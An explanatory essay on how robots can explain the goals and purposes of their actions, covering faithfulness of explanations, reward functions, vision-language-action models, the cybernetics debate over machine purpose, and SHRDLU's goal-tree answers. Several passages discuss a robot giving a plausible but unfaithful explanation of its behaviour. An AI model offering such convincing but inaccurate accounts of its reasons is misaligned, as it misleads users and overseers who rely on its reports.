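# Can machines explain the purpose of their tasks? How robot goals are made clear to users

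## Goals, purposes and reasons: the terms of the question

Explainable robotics is the branch of AI research that tries to build robots whose behaviour people can question and understand. The wish for programs that explain their own output predates the current AI boom. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Goal-driven Agents and Robots*, date it to the era of expert systems, programs such as the medical adviser MYCIN that applied rules collected from human specialists. Most recent work on explainable AI concerns systems that classify data, where an explanation covers a single output such as a diagnosis. A robot acts over time and in pursuit of a goal, so the people around it also want to know what its actions are for.

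Suppose that a household robot with wheels and one arm works in the flat of a man in his eighties. One afternoon it lifts a cup from the low table beside his chair, drives the long way round the sofa and puts the cup on the kitchen counter. He asks it why, and he might have any of these questions in mind:

- Which goal does this step serve? The robot lifted the cup to clear the table. If its software keeps a list of current goals, the answer sits inside the robot.
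- Why is this a sensible way to reach the goal? The short way crosses a rug, and rugs catch the wheels and spill drinks. The robot may hold a number that makes rugs costly to cross, but only the engineers who ran the spill tests know where the number came from.
- Why is the goal worth having, and for whom? The man sees badly and has twice knocked hot tea over himself, so his daughter set the robot to keep the table clear. She knows this and so does he. The manufacturer knows a general version of it, having built the robot to help people stay in their own homes. Nothing in the robot need record any of this.

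Philosophers make similar distinctions about human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which favour an action in the view of a well-informed and impartial observer, from motivating reasons, which the person acted on. It adds explanatory reasons, which explain an action but need not justify it or have motivated the person. For example, if a government taxes sugary drinks, lower child obesity is a normative reason for the tax, but some members of the government may have been motivated by their shares in a low-sugar brand.

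Similarly, if the robot's camera software labels a full cup as empty and the robot takes the cup away, the label explains the action, but there is no reason in favour of it. Motivating reasons apply less easily to robots, because they presuppose someone who sees a consideration as a reason to act, and people have disputed since 1943 whether a machine can have purposes of its own.

### The terms, with the same robot

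A goal is the state or score that people set a machine to reach, which in this case is an empty table. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of what philosophy and psychology can offer the field, treats goals as ends, distinct from the short-term intentions adopted along the way. Gripping the cup is such an intention, because it matters only as a step towards the empty table. A purpose is the benefit to people for which someone set the task, whether or not the machine represents it. The purpose here is to keep the man from scalding himself. If the robot takes his cup before he has finished his tea, it reaches its goal but annoys the person it was there to help. When the goal as programmed or trained differs from the goal people intended, engineers call this a specification problem. In this example, the software covers all cups, although the daughter meant only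 finished ones.

An explanation is an answer to a "why" question about something the machine did or will do. Miller stresses that such questions usually imply a contrast with an unstated alternative. "To clear the table" is a good answer if a user wants to know why the robot moved the cup rather than leaving it. It fails if the user wants to know why the robot put the cup on the counter rather than in the dishwasher, since either would have cleared the table. Miller also warns that showing someone a chain of causes does not amount to explaining. For a robot that plans search and rescue missions, he finds possible answers in the hardware, the model of the world given to the planning software, the planning algorithm and the goal. Showing all four to most people would not help them understand.

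A justification explains why a method is a sensible way to reach the goal, as the remark about the rug does. Miller notes that a justification need not describe how the decision was made. The rug may be a bad place to drive with a full cup, but the robot may have taken the long way because its map has a gap where the short way should be. An explanation is faithful when it describes what actually produced the action. If the gap was the cause, the remark about the rug would be unfaithful, even if it is good advice.

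In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the system's reasoning, with its plausibility, or how convincing people find it. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, since anyone who understood the system would not need the explanation. Their worst case is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the software reached it. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation loses something by simplifying.

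Researchers can test only indirectly whether an explanation is faithful, as the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. For instance, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions. On average the explanations helped, but 5 to 15 per cent of them misled every observer.

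Transparency is how far a given person can find out what a machine is doing and why. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) presents a draft standard from the engineers' association IEEE. The standard defines transparency as a transfer of honest information about the causes of behaviour, in a form meaningful to the recipient. The information may come from the system "or its designers", so a leaflet in the robot's box can explain the robot's purpose when its software can't.

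Calibrated trust is reliance on a machine that matches how reliable it is. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the machine can do, and distrust as trust that falls short of it. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them.

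Lee and See hold that trust depends on what a machine does, how it works and why it was built. A user may trust a robot because it has never dropped a cup, because he understands how it avoids rugs, or because he knows what it is for. They report that trust based on understanding motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance. That finding comes from research on relationships between people, so applying it to robots is only a reasonable guess.

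### How a robot holds a goal

What a robot can explain depends heavily on how its engineers represent its goal. Some robots store a plan as a list or tree of goals and subgoals, written in symbols that a programmer can read. For example, the goal "clear the table" might have the subgoal "remove the cup", which in turn has the subgoal "grasp the cup". Sado and colleagues call machines deliberative if they use an internal model of the world to predict the consequences of actions before they act. The most widely used design is belief-desire-intention, in which the software stores a description of the world, a set of goals and its current plans. The robot in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) draws its explanations from its stored beliefs and intentions.

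With such a tree, the software can explain a step by looking one level up and describe a method by looking one level down. The answers are faithful as long as the tree actually drives the motors. But the software cannot explain the top goal, "clear the table", unless someone has typed in the daughter's reason, and the tree does not record why its author divided the task that way.

Engineers build or train other robots to maximise a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes. For example, the function might award 30 points for a cup on the counter and deduct 1 point for each second and 50 for a spill. The short way takes 8 seconds and carries a 10 per cent risk of a spill, so its expected score is 30 − 8 − 5 = 17. The long way takes 12 seconds with a 1 per cent risk, so its expected score is 30 − 12 − 0.5 = 17.5. The robot therefore goes round the sofa.

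Trade-offs are easy to explain here. The long way loses 4 points on time and gains 4.5 on spills. Sado and colleagues list this kind of reward decomposition among the methods for explaining agents that learn by trial and error. Subgoals are harder to explain, because the formula has no terms for gripping or sofas. The purpose is harder still, because an engineer may have set the penalty at 50 to prevent scalded legs or stained carpets, and the formula would be identical. If the engineers used the formula only during training, the finished robot may not contain it.

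The hardest case is a trained neural policy. A policy is the rule or neural network that turns what a robot senses into what it does, and a neural one consists of numerical weights, often billions of them, with no goal written among them. Much current research concerns one kind, the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, explain that engineers take a network already trained on images and text from the web and train it further to produce actions. They write the result as a policy π(A | I, ℓ, q), the probability of a short run of movements A given the camera images I, the instruction ℓ and readings q of the robot's own position. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) reserves the name for models that generate the control commands directly, which excludes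 those that only choose from a set of ready-made skills.

The instruction "clear the table" enters such a network as a goal in words, but what happens to it afterwards is much less clear. According to *FoveaVLA* (2026), such networks are commonly trained by imitation. People demonstrate tasks on robots, and training adjusts the network until its movements resemble theirs. If the demonstrators always steered round sofas, the network may do so too, but the data show only the detour, not the reason for it. Kadam and Parsa also describe newer training that uses the robot's own attempts and an estimate of how much better than expected each action turned out. That estimate rates movements but gives the network no statement of why the task matters.

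Getting a sentence out of these models is easy, since they descend from language models. Connecting the sentence to the movement is the difficult part. Some models write a reasoning trace, text that a model produces before it acts and that its makers present as its reasons. Kadam and Parsa describe several arrangements:

- The model π0.5 predicts a subtask in words and then the movements, all within one network.
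- In the system Hi Robot, one network writes the subtask and a separately trained network carries it out. "Pick up the cup" is therefore a real input to the controller, although the network that chose those words has no written reasons either.
- Embodied chain-of-thought trains a model to write out plans, subtasks and object positions before it moves. It raised the success rate of the model OpenVLA by 28 percentage points.

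The gain from embodied chain-of-thought is good evidence that the training was useful. It leaves open whether a particular sentence caused a particular movement.

Engineers also combine these forms, and Sado and colleagues classify such machines separately as hybrid agents. A planner might choose the next subgoal while a neural network moves the arm. The answer "to clear the table" then comes from a readable plan, but if the man asks why the robot gripped the cup by its rim, the explanation lies in the network's weights, which he can't read like a plan.

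### Who is asking

The man in the chair needs a short answer now and some way to guess what the robot will do next. Winfield and colleagues imagine a care robot that can answer "why did you do that?" and, at a higher level, "what would you do if I fell down?" A visitor who has never met the robot needs to recognise it as a machine and to know whether it is recording. An engineer trying to stop the robot from removing full cups needs the rule or the training examples that produced the behaviour. After a scald, an investigator needs a record of events and, ideally, of the robot's internal decisions. Winfield and colleagues model this record on the aircraft flight recorder.

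Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, conclude that these audiences need different degrees of truth. Investigators need an explanation drawn from the decision process itself. The user of a service robot, they argue, may do better with an explanation he can understand and accept than with the true one, as long as it fits the behaviour he is likely to see. This is risky, because if the robot attributes its detour to the rug when the map is at fault, the man may roll up the rug and expect the robot to take the short way, only to watch it go round the sofa as before. Sheh and Monteath acknowledge that users may be unable to tell which kind of explanation they have received.

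A robot that moves near people needs to make its goal clear quickly, because a person beside a moving arm has only a moment to decide whether to step back, whereas a bank can explain a refused loan a day later. The motion itself is also a signal, but it can be ambiguous. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistive arm that may not reveal whether it will hand over a cup or set it down. The paper distinguishes legible motion, which shows the goal early, from predictable motion, which matches what people expect once they know the goal. An exaggerated swing towards the user's hand can make the arm more legible but less predictable.

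## Can a machine have a purpose? The dispute over self-guided machines

Someone who sees an assistive arm swing towards his hand and concludes that it is about to pass him the cup has inferred a goal from movement alone. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed that scientists should identify purposes in much the same way, in both animals and machines. Their paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Philosophers soon argued about whether it had described purpose or only something that looks like purpose from the outside.

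The paper came out of war work. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, describes the problem anti-aircraft gunners faced. A shell took up to 20 seconds to reach the height where it exploded, and by then the target had flown about two miles. Wiener wanted to build a machine that would estimate a plane's future position statistically from its earlier ones.

### Purpose as steering by error

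Rosenblueth and colleagues define behaviour as any change in an object, relative to its surroundings, that an observer can detect from outside. What the object is made of does not matter. Its behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. A torpedo that touches a ship's hull has reached such a condition. The paper sorts behaviour with four questions:

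- Does the object supply the energy for what it does? A thrown stone does not, so its behaviour is passive. A soaring bird is passive too, because it only controls energy that comes from outside.
- If the object is active, can an observer interpret its behaviour as directed to a goal? If not, the paper classes the behaviour as random.
- Do signals from the goal correct the behaviour while it is going on? A snake strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to guide the strike. A homing torpedo keeps correcting its course, and the paper calls such behaviour teleological, a word that philosophers use for explanation by ends.
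- Does the object anticipate where the goal will be? An amoeba merely follows a moving source, whereas a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going.

A self-guided machine corrects itself by negative feedback. It measures the gap between its present state and the goal, then acts to close it. Suppose a household robot carrying a cup to the kitchen is 10 centimetres to the left of its planned line. If each correction removes half the error, the robot is 5 centimetres off after one step and 2.5 after two. But if each correction is two and a half times the error, the robot lands 15 centimetres to the right, then 22.5 to the left, and keeps swinging wider. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more until the water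 spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this feedback. This comparison is the best evidence in the paper that the same analysis can apply to bodies and machines.

Many machines fail the paper's test. A clockmaker has a purpose in making a clock, but the hands move round without heading for any final position. People use guns for a purpose, but a gun works just as well when fired at random. The paper describes a roulette wheel as "designed precisely for purposelessness". The homing torpedo passes because reaching the target is part of how it works.

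*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), which places the dispute in the history of ideas about cause, objects to the 1943 paper's treatment of the roulette wheel. The wheel is there to produce random numbers, and a casino would consider one that didn't a costly failure. This is true, but it weakens the 1943 paper only slightly, since that paper concedes the same point about the clock. The article borrows a helpful distinction from the cybernetician Gordon Pask. The purpose *for* a machine is what someone wants before building it, such as a way to light cigarettes without buying matches. The purpose *of* a machine is what an observer ascribes to it afterwards, as archaeologists might if they dug up a lighter and found that it made a flame. The wheel has a purpose in the first sense, but the 1943 definition concerns only the second.

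Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore use "purpose" to mean something closer to a goal. Their definition covers the empty table that the household robot is working towards, but not the scalds that the old man's daughter wanted to prevent. They called the definition "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but kept the concept because they thought nobody could describe voluntary action without it. A person who picks up a glass, for example, chooses to drink but does not choose which muscles to contract.

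Many scientists of the time distrusted talk of purposes because it seemed to imply that a future event could cause a present one. Feedback removes that worry because the torpedo responds to signals that have already reached it. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* makes a parallel point about people. Someone who jogs for her health acts on an existing belief, formed from past experience, that jogging improves health. But nothing in the torpedo's steering connects an activity with a benefit, as her belief does.

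### Taylor's objections and the reply

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, attacked the definition seven years later. The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* carried his criticisms, a reply from two of the three authors, and his rejoinder. In the reply, *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their original paper.

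Some of Taylor's objections in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) concern wording. He pointed out that a still object exhibits "behavior" under the 1943 definition if the things around it move. A rock in a stream would therefore exhibit behavior, but it would not count as purposeful, because the 1943 paper looks for purposes only in objects that supply their own energy. Taylor also complained that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation", although he admitted that a stricter reading would leave the argument unchanged. The vagueness causes more trouble than he acknowledged there, because a torpedo that misses its ship and sinks also ends up in a definite spatial relation to the seabed.

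Taylor raised a more serious objection. He doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless thing without tacitly assuming human purposes. We say that the torpedo was heading for the ship because we know what navies want. He also argued, as summarized in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, that purpose was superfluous because ordinary mechanical causes already explained everything the machine did.

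*The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback devices, opens with an example from Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply. A car follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sensors and controls steered it instead of a human driver.

This is a good answer to the charge that purpose is superfluous. Each turn of the automatic steering has a mechanical cause, but so does each movement of the driver's arms. If a complete set of causes makes purpose redundant in the machine, it also does so in the driver, and Taylor did not want to say that. Describing the car's goal also helps with prediction, because an observer who knows that the car is chasing the man can tell which way it will turn if he jumps left, without knowing anything about its wiring.

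The example only partly answers the objection about picking out the goal. An observer can detect a goal by disturbing the situation and seeing what the machine corrects for. If the man crosses the road and the car crosses too, its goal involves him and not the end of the road. The same test would show that the sunken torpedo had not been seeking the seabed. But until the last few metres, a car following the man to run him down may behave exactly like one following him to return his wallet. If the car has no driver, somebody presumably built it and sent it after him, so the example also leaves open whether the goal is the car's own.

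In his rejoinder, Taylor accepted that the reply had removed some difficulties, but he thought fundamental questions remained. He also accepted the criticism that he had never said what he meant by purpose. He now explained that purposeful behaviour requires an agent who desires some future state of affairs and believes the behaviour will help bring it about. The belief need not be conscious. A man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it.

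Taylor's account explains failed searches better. If someone searches the flat for a cup that is already in the dishwasher, his desire for the cup and his mistaken belief about where it is explain the search. The 1943 definition requires a relation to another object, which makes it hard to say what he is directed towards in the empty living room. But the example of the collapsing chair makes it harder for Taylor to deny that machines have purposes. The main evidence that the man believed the chair would hold him is that he sat on it. A robot that drives round a rug because its map marks the rug as dangerous gives similar evidence, so Taylor needs to explain what the man has that the robot lacks.

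### Jonas and the argument from need

In the early 1950s, the philosopher Hans Jonas accused cybernetics of confusing serving a purpose, as any tool does, with having one. *Naturalized Teleology* (Sachs, 2022) reconstructs his argument, which begins with a human pilot guiding a torpedo. The purpose is the pilot's, and the torpedo is the instrument. Jonas then replaces the pilot with a regulator that links the torpedo's sensors to its steering. He argues that the regulator is just another mechanical part, with no purpose of its own. He also thinks it makes no sense to suppose that the purpose has moved to the torpedo as a whole, and holds that it remains with the people who wanted to sink the ship.

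The torpedo example proves little by itself. A single nerve cell has no purposes either, and Jonas did not conclude from this that people have none. In his view, people differ from the torpedo because they have needs. An organism is separate from its surroundings but depends on them to stay alive, a condition he called "needful freedom". Food therefore matters to a fox in a way that the ship never matters to the torpedo. Jonas thought feedback might be necessary for purpose in living things but could never be enough, because it includes no notion of need, interest or concern.

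Jonas thought that an outside observer could not tell from physics alone that something has needs. An observer who knew every physical law, and nothing else, would see particles coming together for a while and drifting apart, and would have no reason to single out the fox. Jonas wrote that "life can only be known by life", meaning that people recognise it because they are alive themselves.

Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues against cybernetics using a distinction he traces to Aristotle and Kant. A knife has an extrinsic purpose, given to it by its maker or user. An organism has an intrinsic purpose, because its own activity is directed towards its growth, survival and reproduction. Part of the dispute over the 1943 paper comes from the word "intrinsic". Rosenblueth and colleagues also called the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", but they meant that seeking a target is built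 into its operation, unlike a gun's. A torpedo can therefore be intrinsically purposeful in their sense and still have an extrinsic purpose in Nahas's. Nahas also argues that nobody can explain the purposes of agents by comparing them with artefacts, because an artefact has a function only if some agent has a use for it. Wiener's later language fits this view rather well, since in 1960 he warned people to make sure that the purpose put into a machine was the one they really desired.

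Sachs agrees with Jonas that cybernetics failed but rejects the idea that science cannot study need. He relies on recent theoretical biology, which describes an organism as a system whose parts maintain one another, and so the whole, while energy and matter flow through it. On this account, a biologist can investigate whether something has needs by examining how it is organised.

The account concerns living things and would exclude present household robots. A robot that drives to its charger when the battery runs low may look hungry, but it does not make or repair its own motors, and a worn-out gripper stays that way until a person replaces it. It remains open whether engineers could build a machine that maintains itself in the required sense. If Sachs is right that need consists in a kind of organisation, it is hard to see why only evolution could produce it.

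### Dennett on prediction

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought this search for an inner difference was a mistake. In *True Believers* (1981), he describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance uses its material state and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes it will work as its designer intended, which is how most people use an alarm clock. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. People playing against a chess computer take this last stance all the time. They can't trace its circuits, but they can assume it wants to win and will take an undefended queen.

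Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires is just being a system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail with this strategy. One objection is that the strategy works for anything. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and it will stay put. Dennett replies that we learn nothing new from this story, whereas assuming that the chess computer wants to win lets us make predictions that we could get in no other practical way.

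Dennett's account repairs a weakness in the 1943 paper, which said only that an observer "may" interpret behaviour as directed to a goal. Dennett adds the condition that the interpretation must predict behaviour better than simpler ones do. He also treats purpose as a matter of degree. A thermostat barely qualifies, because little about it ties its "beliefs" to heat, and the same device could control the water level in a tank. If it had more senses and more ways to act, its inner states could be about fewer things. Dennett sees no point in this progression at which real beliefs suddenly replace imitations.

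### Searle on borrowed meaning

The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that prediction is the wrong test. He disputed the claim that programs which answered questions about simple stories had understood them. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story never says so.

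Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and questions about it, all in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back symbols that a Chinese reader would see as perfect answers. He has done what a computer does when it runs a program, but he has understood nothing about the story. Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

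Some critics answered that a robot would be different, because its symbols would be connected to the world through cameras and limbs. Searle replied that some of the Chinese symbols reaching his room might come from a camera, and some of those he sends out might drive a motor. He would still be matching shapes, without knowing that the robot had just lifted a cup. Others said that understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and room. He answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and still understand no Chinese. This second answer is less convincing than the first, because it assumes that the man who runs the system must understand whatever the system understands, which is what the critics deny.

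According to Searle, whatever meaning a computer's symbols seem to have comes from the people who program it and read its output. Similarly, he argued that we say an automatic door "knows" when to open because tools are extensions of our purposes, so we find it natural to describe them as if the purposes were theirs. Searle regarded the brain as a machine, so he did not think that being a machine ruled out understanding. He thought that understanding depended on causal powers that brains have and programs lack, though he could not say precisely what they were. William Clancey, who worked on medical expert systems, had his own doubts about what such programs understand.

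Dennett attacked the idea of borrowed meaning in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987). He describes a vending machine that was built to recognise American quarters and then shipped to Panama, where it works equally well on a local coin of the same size and weight. Its inner state when it accepts a coin used to mean "quarter" and now means something else, although nothing inside has changed. Searle would agree so far, but Dennett argues that human meanings are borrowed in the same way, because natural selection shaped our brains for jobs we did not choose. Borrowing therefore cannot disqualify the machine without disqualifying us too. Searle's side can answer that evolution has no intentions, so comparing it to a designer is only a metaphor, and the dispute has not moved much beyond this point.

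### Reciting a reason and understanding it

Suppose the daughter gives the household robot a new line of text telling it to clear cups from the table because her father has scalded himself. When he next asks why it took his cup, the robot truthfully answers, "So that you don't burn yourself," but a tape recorder could have given the same answer.

Someone could test whether the robot does more than recite the reason by putting a glass of cold water on the table, then a bowl of hot soup. The reason doesn't call for removing the water, but it does apply to the soup, even though an instruction about cups doesn't cover it. A robot that leaves the water, moves the soup and can explain why it treated them differently is at least using the reason to decide what to do.

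Dennett would say the robot understands if it succeeded in a wide range of such cases, but he would withdraw that description if a simpler one predicted its behaviour equally well. For example, if the robot moved every container with steam above it, including a humidifier, it would be following a rule about steam. Evidence could change his conclusion more easily than the others in this dispute, whether for or against the robot's understanding.

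Rosenblueth and colleagues had no separate concept of understanding. They could say that the robot now steers by the danger of scalds instead of the number of cups, so that the daughter's purpose has become its goal. That would be an improvement, but the robot still could not learn from feedback why scalds are bad. They wrote that they might stop treating machines and organisms alike if they found a qualitative difference present in all of one group and absent from the other, but they had seen none.

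By the standard of the collapsing chair, the soup example is fair evidence that the robot believes moving the bowl will prevent a burn, which is one half of Taylor's definition. It is poor evidence for the other half, desire, because the robot would act the same way whether it wanted the man to be safe or merely carried out the wishes of someone who did. Taylor's position would be weaker if strangers who knew nothing about the robot's makers could watch it, disturb it and agree on what it wanted.

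The soup example would not impress Jonas, since nothing is at stake for the robot if the man burns himself. A machine that had to keep itself in existence by its own activity would be a harder case for him, and a biologist could use Sachs's criteria to check for one. Yet understanding must involve more than having needs, since a bacterium has needs but knows nothing about hot tea. A nurse can understand why a patient must avoid peanuts without having the allergy herself, though Jonas could say that she knows what it means for something to matter because she has needs of her own. His case depends on whether a machine could learn this from descriptions of other people's needs, and his argument about torpedoes does not settle that question.

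Searle allows that the robot might pass every test of this kind. He even grants that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide enough range, we would reasonably credit it with understanding until we learned that a program was producing the behaviour. To change his mind, we would have to look inside the robot and find the brain's causal powers at work. Because he never specified those powers, nobody knows what to look for. The old man would be as safe from scalds with Searle's robot as with Dennett's. But if Searle is right, the machine is only relaying his daughter's reason, and she is the person to question if he thinks it a bad one.

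## SHRDLU: a program that answered "why" from its list of goals

A robot can relay a person's reason only if it keeps some record of what people asked it to do. SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote for his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1970, kept such a record and used it to answer questions. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program for Understanding* (Winograd, 1971) describes a simulated robot, drawn on a screen, with one hand and an eye. It moved simulated toy blocks and pyramids around on a table. A user typed commands and questions in English, and the program took 5 to 20 seconds to handle each.

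Winograd was mainly interested in language, and he chose the blocks to give the program a simple subject for conversation. He wanted to improve on ELIZA, a well-known program that imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging the user's words. If a user asked for the time, ELIZA could respond with a question about why they wanted to know, but it had no information about time or the user.

### The green pyramid

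In the sample dialogue that Winograd published, the user asks the program to stack up both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. The program puts a large green cube on the large red block. The small red cube has to go on top, but a green pyramid is standing on it, so the program first moves the pyramid out of the way. Some time later the user asks when it picked the pyramid up. It answers that it did so while it was building the stack. He asks why, and then asks why again about each answer:

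- It picked up the pyramid "to get rid of it".
- It got rid of the pyramid "to clean off the red cube".
- It cleaned off the red cube "to put it on a large green cube".
- It put the red cube there to stack up the three blocks.
- It stacked them up "because you asked me to".

These answers follow a tree of goals and subgoals that the program built while carrying out the command. In the version below, brackets mark steps that the program took but did not store in memory. The tree does not show that the program also let go of each block after placing it.

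```
Stack up the three blocks   [reason: "because you asked me to"]
├── Put the large red block on the table
├── Put the large green cube on the red block
└── Put the red cube on the green cube
    └── (Grasp the red cube)
        └── Clear off the red cube
            └── Get rid of the green pyramid
                └── Put the green pyramid on the table
                    └── (Move the hand, grasp, let go)
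```

### From a stored event to an English sentence

Winograd wrote a separate procedure for each kind of goal. The procedure for clearing off an object looks for anything standing on it, calls the procedure for getting rid of that thing, and looks again until the top is clear. To get rid of something, the program tries to put it on the table, or anywhere else if there is no room. It plans the whole action before it moves anything. If one step makes a later step impossible, it goes back and tries another way.

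When one of the more important procedures finishes, it stores an event. A simplified record might read "PUTON E7 pyramid table", where E7 labels the event. With the label, the program stores a start time, an end time and a reason. It measures time with a counter that goes up by one whenever something moves. The reason is the label of the nearest recorded goal higher up the tree. If the goal came straight from the user's sentence, the reason is a special symbol meaning "because you asked me to".

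The program answers the user's first "Why?" as follows:

1. It fills in the missing words from the previous question, which gives "Why did you pick it up?", with "it" still meaning the green pyramid.
2. It looks for the event. The program stores a picking-up only if the user directly commanded it, so here it has to infer one from the fact that it put the pyramid somewhere, which is event E7.
3. It reads the reason stored with E7 and finds the label of a higher goal, getting rid of the pyramid.
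4. It runs a short routine that puts this kind of goal into English. The routine for putting, for example, joins the verb "put", the name of one object, the word "on" and the name of another. A "why" question calls for the form "to put", and a "how" question for "putting".
5. It chooses names for the objects. Normally it adds colour and size until the description fits only one object, but here it prints "it" because the question used that word.

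If the user asks why again, the program repeats the last three steps, starting from the higher goal. To answer a "how" question, it moves down the tree to the subgoals directly below.

Moving up a level is easier than interpreting the dialogue. Van Bergen (2022), in *Processing SHRDLU demo sentence "Why?" with NLI-GO*, describes rebuilding this one exchange in his own language program. The program stores a link from each action to the action that started it and follows that link to find the reason. The exchange still took him four months, and he spent much of that time on pronouns and on words left out of the dialogue. At one stage, the program interpreted "it" as SHRDLU.

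### Why the answers are faithful

SHRDLU's five answers are faithful because the procedures that moved the blocks also produced the record, whereas another program could print the same answers without having had any of these goals. The goal of getting rid of the pyramid appears above E7 because it called the procedure that put the pyramid down. If the user had told the program to put the pyramid on the table, it would have stored his request as the reason and given a different answer. A programmer can check this by reading the procedures.

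SHRDLU's answers can be faithful and still leave things out. Its hand picks up a block by moving directly over the centre of the block's top and switching on an imaginary magnet. The pyramid on top of the cube was in the way, so the program removed it to grasp the cube. But grasping is one of the steps the program doesn't store, so when asked why it cleared the cube, it gives the next goal up, which was to put the cube on a green one. A user might reasonably conclude that the program moved the pyramid to stop it falling off.

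A program with a more detailed memory could fill this gap. In *Memory Model for a Robot*, Perkins (1974) asked Winograd's questions of a program called MAX, which worked in the same world of blocks. MAX also answered that it had cleared the red cube to put it on the green one. When asked further "why" questions, it talked about moving its hand between two sets of coordinates, grasping "block B5" and moving the cube. These answers are more complete, but most people would find them less useful. The comparison concerns only memory, because Perkins asked the questions in a formal notation and added the English later.

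### Where the chain stops

MAX's longer chain ended with "because you ask me to", just as Winograd's did. In SHRDLU the symbol for a request has no reason stored above it, so the program has no answer to another "why". It does not even keep the user's wording. It could store some facts about him. For example, he tells it that he likes blocks which are not red, and it later uses this to work out whether he likes anything in the box. But no procedure connects his tastes with his commands, so even if he had said that he loved tall stacks, the program could not have given this as the reason for building one.

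Winograd's notes on the dialogue make it fairly clear why he requested the stack. He was testing whether the program could handle "both" and "either ... or", and whether it would carry out a command phrased as a question. Nothing in the program represented this purpose.

"Because you asked me to" is a reasonable final answer when the person asking why also gave the order, since he presumably knows his reason. But SHRDLU recognised only two people, "you" and "I". Suppose the household robot ran on the same software and the old man's daughter told it to clear the table. If her father asked why it was doing so, it would say that he had asked it to. An engineer could easily correct this by storing the name of whoever gave the command. Storing the daughter's reason as well would let the robot answer one more "why".

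The chain of explanations also ends at the program's simplest actions. If the user asks how it carried out one of these, it answers that it cannot analyse how. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) explains that the program cannot examine its own procedures, although these determine what it can do. When the user asks whether a pyramid can support another pyramid, the program finds no example on the table and answers that it doesn't know. When the user tells it to stack two pyramids, it tries, fails and prints "I can't", without giving a reason. MAX does better because it tries the action in an imaginary copy of the world and reports that a block with a pointed top cannot support anything.

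Many "why" questions are about choices, and SHRDLU's tree records very little about those. The user had allowed either a green cube or a pyramid in the stack. The program used a green cube, and picked one with nothing on top of it so that it did not have to clear another. If he had asked why it used that cube rather than the other one, it could have answered only that it was building a stack. Each event in the tree records the goal above it, but not the options the program passed over or why its method was sensible. The lack of such justifications later became a problem for the Digitalis Advisor, a medical program. Robots built on beliefs, desires and intentions also draw explanations from stored goals, so their designers face similar questions about what to store.

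### Outside the prepared world

In *An Interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), Winograd said he had "very carefully worked through, line by line" the famous dialogue. The program would probably have answered a new question close enough to one he had prepared, but he never tried to make it ready for other people to use. He blamed the pressure in his field to produce demonstrations, and compared the results to Potemkin villages, which look good from the front and have little behind them. In 1973 he had made a similar complaint about other people's programs, writing that ELIZA impressed people only because its author had severely restricted what it had to understand.

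This admission does not mean the answers about the pyramid were faked. Winograd's thesis includes simplified versions of the procedures that moved the blocks and explains how the program stored its reasons. But the dialogue is poor evidence of how often a stranger would have received a sensible answer.

If the old man asked such a program why it had taken his cup, it would stop and report an unknown word before it reached the tree of goals, because "cup" is not in its dictionary. Adding the word would not be enough, because the routine that names objects can name only blocks, balls, pyramids and a few special items such as the table. Winograd acknowledged that the program could put only specific objects and simple events into English. An engineer would also have to write a new naming routine for each new kind of action, such as wiping or pouring.

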